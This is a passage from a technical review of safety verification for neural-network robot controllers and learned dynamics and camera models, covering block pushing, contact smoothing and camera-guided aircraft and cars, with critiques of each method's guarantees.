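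To find B, the method divides the safe states into regions and bounds the network's output in each with linear functions. It then searches for a suitable polynomial, writing each condition as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. The results depend heavily on the size of the network and the number of regions. For a pendulum with two state variables, the guaranteed probability was 99.5% with one hidden layer and 49% with five. For a pole on a cart, increasing the number of regions from 960 to 3,840 raised the guaranteed probability from 37.5% to 59.9% but increased the computing time from 18 minutes to nearly four hours. For a wheeled robot with five state variables, the guaranteed probability was zero. Adding a corrective action in the riskiest regions raised the probability to 95% for nearly all the models.

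The published figures for the loops without correction fit the formula only with a horizon of N = 1, so either the guaranteed probabilities cover a single step or the listed β has already been multiplied by N. One pendulum, for instance, has β = 0.388 and a guaranteed probability of 59.7%, but with N = 2 the formula could give at most 22.4%.

Mazouz and colleagues prove their bound for the noisy network, and the probability is over the noise. An engineer could match the noise to the size of the model's errors, but those errors are not random in the same way. A model that is wrong in some state is wrong in the same direction every time the robot returns to that state. One hundred independent errors with a typical size of 0.01 largely cancel and add up to about 0.1, whereas one hundred errors of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1. Far from the data, the errors may also be much larger than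 the noise, and checking the barrier condition would not reveal this.

Ten Voorde matched the noise to the model's errors in this way, using a different verification method, and then compared the results with the simulated cart. The controller had to steady the pole within two seconds without running off the rail. In the slice of starting states examined, simulations of the network and of the cart succeeded and failed from nearly the same states. But the formal analysis was too loose to certify any start in that slice as at least 95% likely to succeed. The agreement is evidence that the network was accurate, but the analysis produced no guarantee of success to carry over to the cart.

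### Planning beyond the data

A trusted domain is of no use to a robot that has to cross a region where nobody has collected data. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, allow such crossings and widen the safety margins on the way. They set the margins by conformal prediction. The basic method counts all past errors equally, whereas theirs gives each calibration point (a state and action with a known error) a weight that depends on its distance d from the planned state and action:

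w = ρ^d

with ρ between 0 and 1, so nearby errors count most. A second network predicts how large the error is likely to be in each direction, and the calibration errors show by how much to scale that prediction. The result is an ellipsoid around each predicted state, usually larger where the model is less accurate.

The method also gives the unknown error at the planned point a weight of 1 and treats that error as infinite. The margin is finite only if this weight is at most a fraction α of the total weight, where α is the allowed chance of failure. In the experiments α was 0.1/15 for each step of a 15-step plan, so the calibration points needed a combined weight of at least 149. If ρ is 0.5, 2,000 calibration points at a distance of 3 would have a combined weight of 250, and the margin would be finite. At a distance of 4 their combined weight would be 125, and the margin would be infinite.

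A finite margin may still be too small. The probability that it contains the true error is at least

1 − α − gap

where the gap measures how much the distribution of errors changes between the calibration points and the planned point. Nobody knows this change in advance. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that it grows by at most c per unit of distance, which limits the gap to 2c times the weighted average distance. In the example with points at a distance of 3, a c of just 0.01 allows a gap of 6% per step, nine times α. Over 15 steps the possible failures add up to almost 100%, so the guarantee is nearly empty.

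The assumption also fits poorly with the paper's model of the robot, which is deterministic, so the error at a given state and action is a single number. The paper measures change by total variation distance, which is at its maximum whenever the errors at two states differ, however close the states are. The assumption is more natural for a robot whose errors vary randomly from one attempt to the next.

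The planner uses the resulting margins to optimize the path, the feedback and the tube around the path together, so that every state in the tube avoids the obstacles. It takes the first action, adds the error it has just observed to the calibration set, and plans again. Each step took 0.13 seconds for a car and 0.22 seconds for a quadcopter with twelve state variables.

The probability here is taken over both the random draw of the calibration data and the errors the robot encounters, and the guaranteed probability of safety falls with each new plan. With α = 0.1/15, a single 15-step plan is safe with probability at least 90% if the gap is zero. If the robot replans after every step, the guaranteed probability falls to zero after 150 steps. The theorem also requires the calibration data to be independent of the states the robot visits. But the planner uses those data to choose its path, and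 it tends to choose paths through places where the margins are small, including places where the margins are too small by chance.

In one simulated test, a car had to cross a gap between two regions with training data. In the gap, the real steering pulled it towards an obstacle. Planning with the learned model and no margins failed in two of ten runs, a fixed-size margin failed in one, and the ellipsoids failed in none. In another test, a quadcopter had to fly around a sphere surrounded by a 20-centimetre layer of air in which it sank unexpectedly. It succeeded in eight of ten runs with the ellipsoids and four of ten without margins, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. One of the two failures with the ellipsoids was numerical and caused no collision. For the other, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the tubes may need to widen faster. The software also omits the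 theory's allowance for the error of approximating the motion by straight lines, on the grounds that this error is small in practice.

Another test placed the car's whole route outside the training data. The car reached its goal, but its margins were too small at first because the model's errors fell outside the ellipsoids. The errors gradually came back inside as the car collected new data, and did so sooner when the original calibration set was smaller, because each new observation then counted for more.

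## A robot arm pushing a block: reachable sets in training and planning

A block on a table moves only while something pushes it, and it usually turns as it slides. Shifting the point of contact by a few millimetres can change which way it turns. In a common test of learned dynamics models, a robot arm holding a small cylindrical pusher must push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle while keeping the block out of a forbidden area. The pusher cannot pull, so the arm has to move it around to the other side of the block to push the block back.

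Keyi Shen is the first author of two studies of this task. The first looks for good sequences of pushes. The second computes reachable sets for the block and uses these sets to train the model and to choose the pushes.

### Searching for a plan with branch-and-bound

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BaB-ND*, trained a network on 32,000 simulated episodes of 30 random pushes each. The network receives the positions of four points on the block relative to the pusher, together with the pusher's next movement, and predicts where the four points will be afterwards. The planner then looks for the sequence of movements with the lowest total cost:

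Σ over t of [ w_t ‖x_t − x*‖ + λ d_t ]

Here x_t is the predicted position of the block's four points and x* is the target. The weight w_t grows during the plan, so distance from the target counts most near the end. The number d_t measures how deep the pusher or any of the four points is inside an obstacle, and λ is a large constant. The training data contain no obstacles, so obstacles enter the problem only through this cost.

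A plan of 20 pushes consists of 40 numbers. Most planners for learned models try many random plans and then concentrate on variations of the best ones, so they can miss a good plan that is very different from the best early ones. BaB-ND adapts branch-and-bound. It treats the possible plans as a 40-dimensional box, splits the box in two, tries random plans in each half, and estimates the lowest cost that any plan in each half could have. If every plan in one half has a cost of at least 4, and the planner has already found a plan with a cost of 3 in the other half, it can discard the first half. It keeps splitting and searching the most promising boxes.

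Ordinary bound propagation through 20 copies of the network gives bounds too loose to discard many plans, so BaB-ND replaces the proved range of each hidden unit with the range observed in the random plans it has tried. It also stops the propagation at some of these units, before reaching the actions. The resulting bounds are much tighter but no longer sound. For example, suppose the plans in a box cost 1 − ReLU(z), where z can be anything from −1 to 1, but all the plans tried so far have z between −0.8 and 0.3. The estimated lower bound is 0.7, while the best plan in the box costs 0. A planner that had already found a plan costing 0.5 elsewhere would discard the box and lose the best plan. Shen and colleagues accept this deliberately because they need a good plan, not a proof that no better one exists.

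BaB-ND found better plans than the alternatives. In one comparison on the T-shaped block with obstacles, the remaining cost at the end of its plan was 0.23, against 1.04 for the best of five other planners. Mixed-integer programming, which can find the best plan exactly, solved 6 of 36 simplified problems to optimality within five minutes and found no plan for 27. BaB-ND handled the largest of these problems, which had 20 pushes and a network of more than 500,000 parameters. It also worked on a real robot arm, which pushed blocks, sorted a pile of small pieces and laid a rope in a slot.

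The bounds contributed only part of the improvement. Replacing them with zero, so the planner could not use them to discard anything, raised the average cost for the T-shaped block from 31.98 to 32.34. With the bounds still at zero, switching off the method for choosing which boxes to split raised the cost to 34.62.

Improving the plan does not guarantee safety, because the search considers only one predicted path from one exactly known starting state. The obstacle penalty is zero as soon as the predicted path is clear, so the planner will choose a path that misses an obstacle by a millimetre over one that misses it by 5 centimetres if the closer path gets the block to the target sooner. The penalty is also calculated only for the pusher and four points on the block, so an obstacle can overlap the block between those points without penalty unless the planner treats the obstacle as larger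 than it is. Above all, the plan depends on the model's accuracy, and Shen and colleagues warn that the model may predict that a push reaches the target when the real push overshoots it.

### One linear formula for the motion and the network

Shen and Chou replace the single predicted path with a reachable set. Their tool, DiffReach, describes the block and pusher with five state variables: the block's position and angle, and the pusher's position. It writes every set in the form

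x = c + Ae + r

where c is the centre, each entry of e lies between −1 and 1, and r lies somewhere in a small box. The matrix A records how the state variables vary together, and the box absorbs everything that the straight-line part leaves out. This is a simple Taylor model, the kind of set that the quadrotor tools above use, but with nearly all the curved terms removed.

DiffReach keeps the linear terms and, as an option, their products with time. Removing the other nonlinear terms makes the computation fast. The number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model changes from one step to the next, but a graphics processor works best with arrays of a fixed size. With 72 state variables, the matrix A has about 5,000 entries, while a full set of quadratic terms would need nearly 200,000.

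The bounds on a network must fit the same formula, which requires the upper and lower lines to be parallel. For a single ReLU whose input z runs from −1 to 1, parallel lines give

0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5

which is the same as ReLU(z) = 0.5z + r, with r between 0 and 0.5. The output of the network is then a set of the same type as its input, and DiffReach can pass it straight on to the equations of motion. The price is that the tool can no longer choose the slope of the lower line freely, which may make the bound looser.

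Shen and Chou note that earlier tools built from the same parts typically convert the set to a plain box before bounding the network. For pushing, this can lose the most important fact, which is the gap between the pusher and the block. Suppose the pusher is at p = e and the block is at b = e + 2, in centimetres, where e is between −1 and 1. The gap is always exactly 2. A box records only that p is between −1 and 1 and b is between 1 and 3, which allows any gap from 0 to 4, including contact. DiffReach keeps the exact gap by substituting the formula for x into the network's first layer and bounding the network as a function of e and r.

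For a robot under neural control, DiffReach repeats four steps:

1. Bound the controller over the present set, which gives the possible commands as a linear formula in the same e.
2. Add the commands to the state as extra variables that stay constant until the next update.
3. Propagate this larger state through the equations of motion in small time steps, checking the error interval at each one.
4. Start again from the resulting set at the next update.

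The equations of motion can come from physics or from a second network. During planning, the actions are fixed numbers, so DiffReach only has to bound the learned model once per step.

The program can differentiate the whole chain to compute how a change to a network's weights, or to a planned push, would change the width of the final set. It can also process many sets at the same time. In a test with 128 starting sets and a horizon of ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that bounded all the steps jointly, though CROWN's sets were slightly tighter. On the continuous quadrotor equations, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its sets were far looser and became infinite in up to 95% of cases.

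Fast computation makes it practical to refine a bound that is too loose. In one example, splitting the starting set into eight pieces cut the total volume from 92 to 28 and raised the computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement cut the volume to 18 and took 108 milliseconds.

### Training a model to have narrow sets

Shen and Chou train the block model on two quantities at once:

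L = L_pred + λ L_reach

The first is the prediction error over several steps, in which the model has to continue from its own predictions:

L_pred = average over t of w_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²

where x̂_t is the prediction and x_t is the recorded state. For the second, DiffReach starts from a small box around each recorded starting state and computes the reachable sets under the recorded pushes. It then adds up the widths of these sets over all steps and all state variables to get a total V:

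L_reach = average over episodes of log(1 + V)

The logarithm keeps a few very wide sets from dominating the training. Halving V from 1,000 to 500 lowers the loss by about 0.7, when it would lower it by 500 without the logarithm.

The horizon starts at a single step and gradually lengthens, as in Wu and colleagues' drone training. Meanwhile, the program shrinks the starting box from a large size to the size the planner will use. The same method trains neural controllers, except that the first term measures how well the controller imitates a conventional one and how closely the resulting motion follows the recorded motion.

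Shen and Chou compared ordinary and certified training on 1,000 random starting sets, for both the block and a quadrotor. Certified training made the predictions and the tracking slightly less accurate but the reachable sets much tighter. To gauge the remaining looseness, they also simulated 64 states from each starting set with the true dynamics and measured the volume of the box around the results. The reachable sets from certified training were much closer to this volume than those from ordinary training.

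However, training a dynamics model to have narrower reachable sets doesn't make the real block any easier to predict. Suppose small differences in the block's real position double with every push, x' = 2x, but the width penalty leads training to a model in which they grow by only half, x' = 1.5x. From a starting error of ±0.1, the model's reachable set after five pushes is ±0.76. A perfect verifier will prove that this is correct for the model, but the real block can be anywhere within ±3.2. CT-BaB, the method for hovering quadrotors, also trains on bounds, but it changes the controller, so narrower sets make the robot itself less sensitive to errors, assuming the equations of motion are right.

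The prediction loss counteracts this, since a model that is wrong about how differences grow will also predict badly. How much it helps depends on the weight λ and on the data. Pushes that strongly magnify errors may be rare in random data, in which case they contribute little to the average prediction error. The comparison with simulated states is useful evidence because it uses the true dynamics, but it mostly compares volumes, and two sets with the same volume can contain different states. Shen and Chou also plot the sets over the simulated states, and the two overlap closely. A stricter test would count how often the true state falls outside the computed set.

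### Choosing pushes with the sets

The planner works by trial and selection. It samples many sequences of pushes, predicts the path for each, computes the reachable sets for all of them in parallel, and gives each sequence the cost

Σ over t of c(x̂_t, u_t) + C · max(0, −G)

The first part is the usual cost of reaching the goal. G scores the safety of the reachable sets, for instance by the smallest distance between any of them and the forbidden area, counted as negative if they overlap. The planner therefore penalizes an unsafe plan in proportion to how unsafe it is, and C scales the penalty. G can also penalize sets for being large. The planner may then adjust the best plan by gradient descent to shrink its sets further. The arm carries out the first few pushes, measures where the block is, and plans again.

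Shen and Chou state the problem with a hard constraint, G ≥ 0, but solve this softer version, which is much easier to solve by sampling. If C is too small, the softer version can favor an unsafe plan. Suppose one plan has an objective value of 10 and its reachable set overlaps the forbidden area by 0.5, while a safe plan has an objective value of 14. The planner chooses the unsafe plan when C = 5, because its total is 12.5, but chooses the safe plan when C = 20, because the unsafe plan's total rises to 20. Even a very large C does not help if every sampled plan is unsafe, because the planner still returns the one with the lowest total.

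The planner could close this gap by checking the chosen plan before carrying it out and rejecting it if G is below zero. It already has the reachable sets needed for this check. For a block on a table, a simple fallback is to stop the pusher, because friction stops the block almost at once. Stopping is harder for a drone, which needs room to brake.

The experiments compared three combinations: the new planner with a model from certified training, an ordinary planner with the same model, and an ordinary planner with an ordinary model. All three succeeded about equally often when disturbances were absent or small. Under large disturbances, the new planner with the certified model succeeded more often, and the ordinary planner with the ordinary model did much worse, especially when flying a quadrotor around a spherical obstacle. In one failure of the ordinary planner and model, the planner moved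 the pusher too close to the T-shaped block and accidentally knocked it out of position, and the arm could not recover.

Testing the ordinary planner with the certified model helps separate the effect of planning from the effect of training. The missing fourth combination, the new planner with an ordinary model, would show whether the new planner can work at all without certified training. An ordinary model's reachable sets may well be so wide that nearly every plan looks unsafe.

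Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a real Kuka arm pushing a T-shaped block, where it produced about ten new plans a second, or five with the gradient adjustment. This shows that a computer can calculate reachable sets fast enough for a slow task such as pushing. The demonstration was qualitative, so it gives no failure rate for the real arm.

### Larger robots and longer horizons

Shen and Chou ran two further tests of how well the reachability computation scales. The first used six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, with spring-like forces pulling each drone towards the centre of the group. The starting positions and velocities were uncertain by ±0.05, and the horizon was 100 steps, or two seconds. Along the position dimensions, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by simulating 100,000 starting states. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds, compared with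 2.2 seconds for the simulations.

Some of the extra 37% is there because the sampled set is narrower than the true one, not because the computed set is loose. With 36 uncertain starting values, even 100,000 random samples will almost never include a state in which all of them are near their limits at once. However, a set that is 1.37 times as wide as it should be in each of three directions has about 2.6 times the volume.

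The second test was an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. The joint speeds were uncertain by 0.1 radians per second, and the horizon was one second. The computed set of possible positions for the end of the arm was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled set in one direction and 1.96 times as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44, and the computation still took less than 0.4 seconds. The arm has fewer state variables than the swarm but looser sets, so the number of variables alone does not determine how hard a system is to bound; in an arm, an error at one joint also moves everything beyond it.

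Long horizons remain difficult. The next table shows how the quadrotor's sets grew when Shen and Chou extended the horizon to as much as five times its length in the training comparison. Each figure is the median, over the flights, of the computed set's volume divided by the sampled set's volume.

| Horizon | Planning model | Neural controller | Neural controller, 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
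| 2× | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 4× | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5× | 1.89 | 18.6 | 6.2 |

With a horizon five times as long, the sets for the neural controller were 18.6 times too large. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw reduced this factor to 6.2.

Even these figures are too favourable, because the medians leave out flights whose computed sets grew to infinite size. This happened in 42% of flights without splitting and 24% with it. Splitting seems to make the sets looser at twice the horizon because it keeps them finite for some of the most difficult flights, which then count towards the median.

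The planning model has much better results in the table, but its task is easier. It describes the quadrotor only by its position and takes a commanded velocity as its action. If two drones at the same point receive the same command while one is hovering and the other is flying fast, they will be in different places a moment later. The model has to give the same prediction for both, so its sets can be tight even though it leaves out much of what determines the real motion.

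### What the certificate covers

Shen and Chou call their sets certified and state that the guarantee is "with respect to the learned dynamics". If the real starting state is in the starting box and the model is exactly right, the real state will be in the computed set at every step.

The planner's sets start from a box around the measured state, which allows for measurement error but not for new errors during the pushes. For the T-shaped block, this box extends 0.05 in each direction. By the previous section's formula with L = 1, an error of up to 0.01 per push could put the block 0.1 away from its predicted position after ten pushes, twice as far as the box extends. Frequent replanning helps in practice because each new plan begins from a fresh measurement. But there is no proof that a safe plan will still exist at the next measurement, or that the controller will follow the plan closely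 enough for the planner's sets to apply to the real motion.

As a remedy, Shen and Chou propose adding a bound on the model's error, for example from conformal prediction. DiffReach could easily include one by enlarging the box that contains r by the error margin after each step and carrying the extra width into later steps. The sets would then cover the real block with a stated probability, subject to the previous section's conditions on calibration data. They would also be wider, so the planner would find fewer safe plans.

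Such a margin is hard to choose for pushing because the model's errors vary widely in size. Suppose the pusher strikes the block in 3% of the test steps, and the prediction is wrong by about a centimetre in those steps and by less than a millimetre in the rest. A margin chosen to cover 95% of the errors would then be less than a millimetre wide. It would achieve that coverage but be too small every time the pusher strikes the block.

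### What happens at the moment of contact

Contact is difficult for all the methods in this section. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a robot that touches its surroundings switches abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, each with its own equations. A single Lyapunov or barrier function often does not hold across all of them, so a proof may need a separate function for each. Physical limits, such as the maximum allowed force, also depend on the type of contact.

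The usual kinds of neural network are continuous functions, so their outputs cannot jump. When a slow pusher touches a block at rest, the block reaches the pusher's speed almost instantly, but a network has to spread this change over some distance. Suppose the pusher moves at 10 centimetres per second, and the model raises the block's speed steadily from zero to 10 as the gap between them changes by a centimetre. If the robot's estimate of the gap is in the middle of that centimetre and accurate to within a millimetre each way, the model's reachable set contains speeds from 4 to 6 centimetres per second. The real block is either still or moving at 10, so both possible outcomes are outside the set, even though the verifier computed it correctly from the model.

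Certified training can make this worse because it penalises wide reachable sets, which favours a gradual change in speed over a sharp one. A sharp change widens the sets by turning a small uncertainty about the gap into a large uncertainty about the motion. Shen and Chou acknowledge that their framework is mainly for smooth or learned dynamics and that contact remains a challenge.

Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, deal with this problem directly, though for a physics model instead of a learned one. In exact contact physics, either the gap between two objects is zero or the force between them is, so

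force × gap = 0

Under this equation, small changes in the pusher's movement have no effect on the block while the two are apart, so the gradient is zero and gives a planner no direction to follow. Engineers therefore often replace the zero on the right side with a small positive number κ. The pusher then exerts a weak force on the block before reaching it, and the planner can use the resulting gradient to choose which way to move.

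The smoothed model also lets the pusher move a block without touching it, which a real pusher cannot do. Suppose the pusher stops 3 millimetres short of the block, one unit of force moves the block by 1 millimetre, and κ is 4. A force of 1 then satisfies the model, because it widens the gap to 4 millimetres and the product of gap and force equals κ. A planner can exploit this error to reach the goal in the model, leaving the real block short of the goal.

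Li and Chou prove a bound on the error:

true next state = smoothed next state + Ew, with each entry of w between 1 and 2

The program calculates the matrix E, which has one column for each contact, from how quickly the contact forces change with κ. In the example, E is −0.8, so the block's true movement lies between 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 millimetres, a range that contains the correct answer, zero. The correction always has the same sign because a smoothed contact always pushes too hard.

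The planner follows the gradients of the smoothed model, but hard constraints require the whole tube of possible true states to stay within the safety limits. In 1,000 simulated tasks in which two arms moved a bucket on a table, none of its runs broke a limit. An existing method that relies on the smoothed model broke a limit in 3.1% of runs, when the arms collided or the bucket fell off the table. Goal errors were slightly smaller with the new method.

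The proof assumes that the contacts do not affect one another, which is not strictly true when two arms hold one bucket. A numerical check on the bucket suggests that the formula still works when the interaction is weak enough, as it was in all the experiments. The tube also leaves out the error from treating small deviations from the plan as linear. In a task with a box, the planner had to round off the box's corners to find a good plan. The bound doesn't cover this rounding, so the box left its tube by a small, steady amount.

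The method also assumes slow movements and exactly known masses, shapes and friction. In a test with real arms, where these values were not known exactly, the bucket stayed mostly but not entirely inside the tube. Computing a plan took 86 seconds for the simulated bucket and about ten minutes for turning a cube in a simulated robot hand, a task with 22 state variables. DiffReach plans in a tenth of a second, but it uses a learned model whose errors at contact nobody has bounded.

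## Aircraft steered by camera: verification with learned models of what the camera sees

A machine steered by camera needs a model of what it sees as well as a model of how it moves, because its controller acts on an image instead of a state. If P is the camera, and e is everything besides the state that affects the picture, such as sunlight or tyre marks, one step of the loop is

x' = f(x, π(P(x, e)))

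The lidar quadrotor's sensor had a simple formula for P, because each ray measured the distance to the ground, but no formula gives the images that a real camera could record from a given spot on a runway. Checking the controller on every possible image doesn't help, because almost all combinations of pixel values look like static, and the controller may do anything on those images.

Researchers replace the camera with a model whose outputs a verifier can bound. Some build the model from the geometry of the scene, and others train a network to generate the images. The proof covers only the images that the model can produce, so it holds for the real aircraft only if those include the images its camera will record.

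### TaxiNet: joining an image generator to the controller

TaxiNet is a network that helps a Cessna 208B taxi along the middle of a runway. It receives the view from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle φ:

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

p' = p + vΔt sin θ

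θ' = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxiing speed (5 metres per second), Δt is the time step, and L is the distance between the front and rear wheels (5 metres).

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues verified this loop using a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network to generate images and a second to distinguish them from real ones. The generator here takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are free numbers that represent variation in the image at a fixed position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The training images were 10,000 views from the flight simulator X-Plane.

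The generator's output is the controller's input, so joining the two gives a single network that turns four numbers into a steering angle. The verifier can then work with ranges for these four numbers instead of for 128 pixels. Most verifiers could not handle the original generator, so Katz and colleagues first trained a smaller ReLU network to copy it.

The analysis divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. For starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank towards the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so it also contains the aircraft's state at all later times. A separate check showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. That check was inconclusive for starts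 near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

All the training images come from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, which the aircraft covers in 40 seconds. The unlimited guarantee therefore applies only to a runway that keeps looking like those 200 metres. The guarantee also depends on the range of the latent variables, which has no physical basis. Katz and colleagues first set the range to −1 to 1, then narrowed it to −0.8 to 0.8 because the generator produced artefacts near the limits.

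### Bounding the camera, controller and motion together

The earlier method for TaxiNet bounds the steering angle and the heading separately, so it loses the correlation between them. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) instead bounds the generator, the controller and the motion together, over several time steps, before rounding the result up to whole cells. On TaxiNet, bounding two steps at a time reduced the final set of reachable cells from 661 to 240. This required an exact verifier, nnenum, because alpha,beta-CROWN's initial rough range for the steering angle was so wide that the tangent became infinite.

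The second case is a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and the controller updates the brakes 20 times a second. Starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second are divided into 10,000 cells.

With one step per chain, the method could not prove any cell safe, even with the car 60 metres away and almost stationary. Each cell is 0.6 metres wide, and a car that creeps forward by a centimetre may enter the next one. Rounding then expands the car's possible positions to that whole cell, so in the computation the car can advance one cell per step and cover the 60 metres in about five seconds. With three steps per chain, the method proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 unresolved. Halving the update rate to 10 times a second cut the unresolved share from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the car braked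 slightly worse.

### Cameras built from geometry

A runway is a simple shape, so one can also calculate its image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft on its landing approach. The camera records a 16-by-16 image in which a pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise.

Perspective involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state through the points where the ends of the runway appear in the image. Finding which pixels an edge crosses then comes down to checking whether pairs of numbers have the same sign, and ReLUs can do that:

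a and b have the same sign when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, where |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The weights of this network come from the camera's dimensions, not from training. It needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge of the runway, or about 35,000 in all.

To verify the landing, the method divides the states into 4,096 cubes. It calculates how much the controller's action may vary within a cube without the aircraft reaching a specified unsafe state in 20 steps (two seconds of flight). A network verifier then checks that the action stays within that limit. Each cube took 76 seconds on average, so checking all 4,096 one after another would take about 86 hours. The published timings cover 100 random cubes and the first 500.

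The claim that the network reproduces the camera exactly is flawed. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, while a pixel jumps from 0 to 1 as the runway's edge enters it. Unless a threshold follows the ReLUs, the network must therefore produce some values between 0 and 1, which the camera never produces. The model also leaves out noise and everything except the two edges.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the approach to any flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign, and allow for noise. They use the geometric model to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, with an error of at most

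E₀ + L n

where E₀ is the bound for a perfect image, L is the network's Lipschitz constant and n is a limit on how far noise can change the image. The noisy pixels may be anywhere, including all together along the object's outline. A large object blocking the view or a change in the lighting can exceed the limit, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

This result could supply the limit on sensor error that a closed-loop proof assumes, but its proof has a gap. It uses a Lipschitz constant for the geometric camera, and a camera with binary pixels has none, because the smallest movement can flip a pixel. The part about detecting the object uses this constant to conclude that any two sufficiently close camera positions produce identical images. The image would then be the same from every position, since small steps can connect any two positions. E₀ depends on the same constant, so it also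 needs a different argument.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles scenes too complicated to describe with a few straight lines. It represents a scene by Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs in three dimensions, and computes lower and upper bounds on every pixel's value over a set of camera positions. The bounds apply to the scene as the splats represent it.

### Deterministic world models: one image for each state

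A world model predicts what a robot will observe. In the two studies that follow, ordinary equations predict the next state and a network generates the corresponding image, so the world model has the same role as the generator in TaxiNet.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the latent variables. Nobody knows what range to give them, and a wide range makes the reachable sets grow quickly. Their network draws exactly one image for each state. They train it on

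L = weighted pixel error + λ ‖π(Î) − π(I)‖²

where I is the camera's image, Î is the network's version and π is the controller. The second term penalizes images that lead the controller to a different action. It makes the model more faithful where it matters, but ties it to one controller.

The original version of the study computes reachable sets in four steps:

1. Describe the set of states as a star set, which is a zonotope with extra linear constraints.
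2. Pass it through the world model to get a set of images.
3. Pass the images through the controller to get a set of actions.
4. Bound the next states over all combinations of these states and actions, and repeat for 20 steps.

The test systems were three standard control exercises with 96-by-96-pixel images: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. For each system, verifying 3,600 to 6,400 starting cells took 1.5 to 3.5 hours on 64 processor cores.

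A 2026 revision adds a braking car, replaces star sets with bound propagation, and changes how the method splits the starting set into boxes. The method now uses a statistical model fitted to simulations to choose which boxes to try first, then splits each unresolved box along the variable that most affects the controller's actions over the whole run. Considering the whole run matters for variables that the camera cannot see. Worn brakes, for example, do not alter the first image, but they change the distance to the car in front, and so change later images.

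The table shows how much of the starting set remained unresolved when time ran out.

| System | State variables | Time limit | Even splitting | Action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 2 | 400 s | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 22.7% | 4.3% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 800 s | 27.5% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | 800 s | 87.2% | 55.6% |

The braking car has two extra variables, the strength of its brakes and its deceleration without braking. A splitting rule based only on the current action never split either variable and left 83% unresolved.

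With the same verifier and the same starting boxes, the deterministic model's reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times smaller than those of a GAN. Part of this advantage comes from covering fewer images, since the deterministic model produces only one image per state. That is appropriate for these exercises, whose simulators draw the scene from the state alone, but not for TaxiNet, where an aircraft with the same p and θ may or may not have a centre-line dash in view. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that large changes in lighting may be a problem for their model.

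### Stochastic world models: sunlight as an input

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latent variables but give them a physical meaning. For the colour version of the braking car, the only one is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The network first draws features h of the scene from the state, then adjusts their brightness according to the latent variable z:

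(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

The functions γ and β are linear, so standard verifiers can bound the result. Because they act on whole feature maps, the state largely determines the shapes in the image and the sun determines their appearance. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

The verification covers 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, and applies methods that need increasingly more computation to each cell. It first simulates from thousands of random starts to look for a collision. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards, splitting the cell where the bounds are too loose, and then tries bounding several steps as one chain. For the cells that remain, it carries the forward set to an intermediate step and works backwards from collision states to show that no state in that set can lead to a collision.

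| Camera model | Study | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 3,867 grey cells that the earlier study had not proved safe, the forward sets decided 2,759 and the backward step 1,105. The backward step also proved all 2,669 cells from the earlier study, and 4,216 of the 4,677 safe cells in the colour version. Bounding several steps as one chain, the main advance in the earlier study, decided only three cells. The program had not yet reached the unresolved colour cells, except for three, and finishing them might bring the total computing time to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

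Most of the collisions are unavoidable. With the published constants, full braking slows the car by 7.9 metres per second squared, which is too little to prevent a collision from nearly a third of the starting region. In the colour version, some of the other collisions may occur only because the model lets the sun's altitude change freely at every step, a twentieth of a second. This freedom does not weaken the safety proofs, since they also cover every case in which the sun's altitude stays constant.

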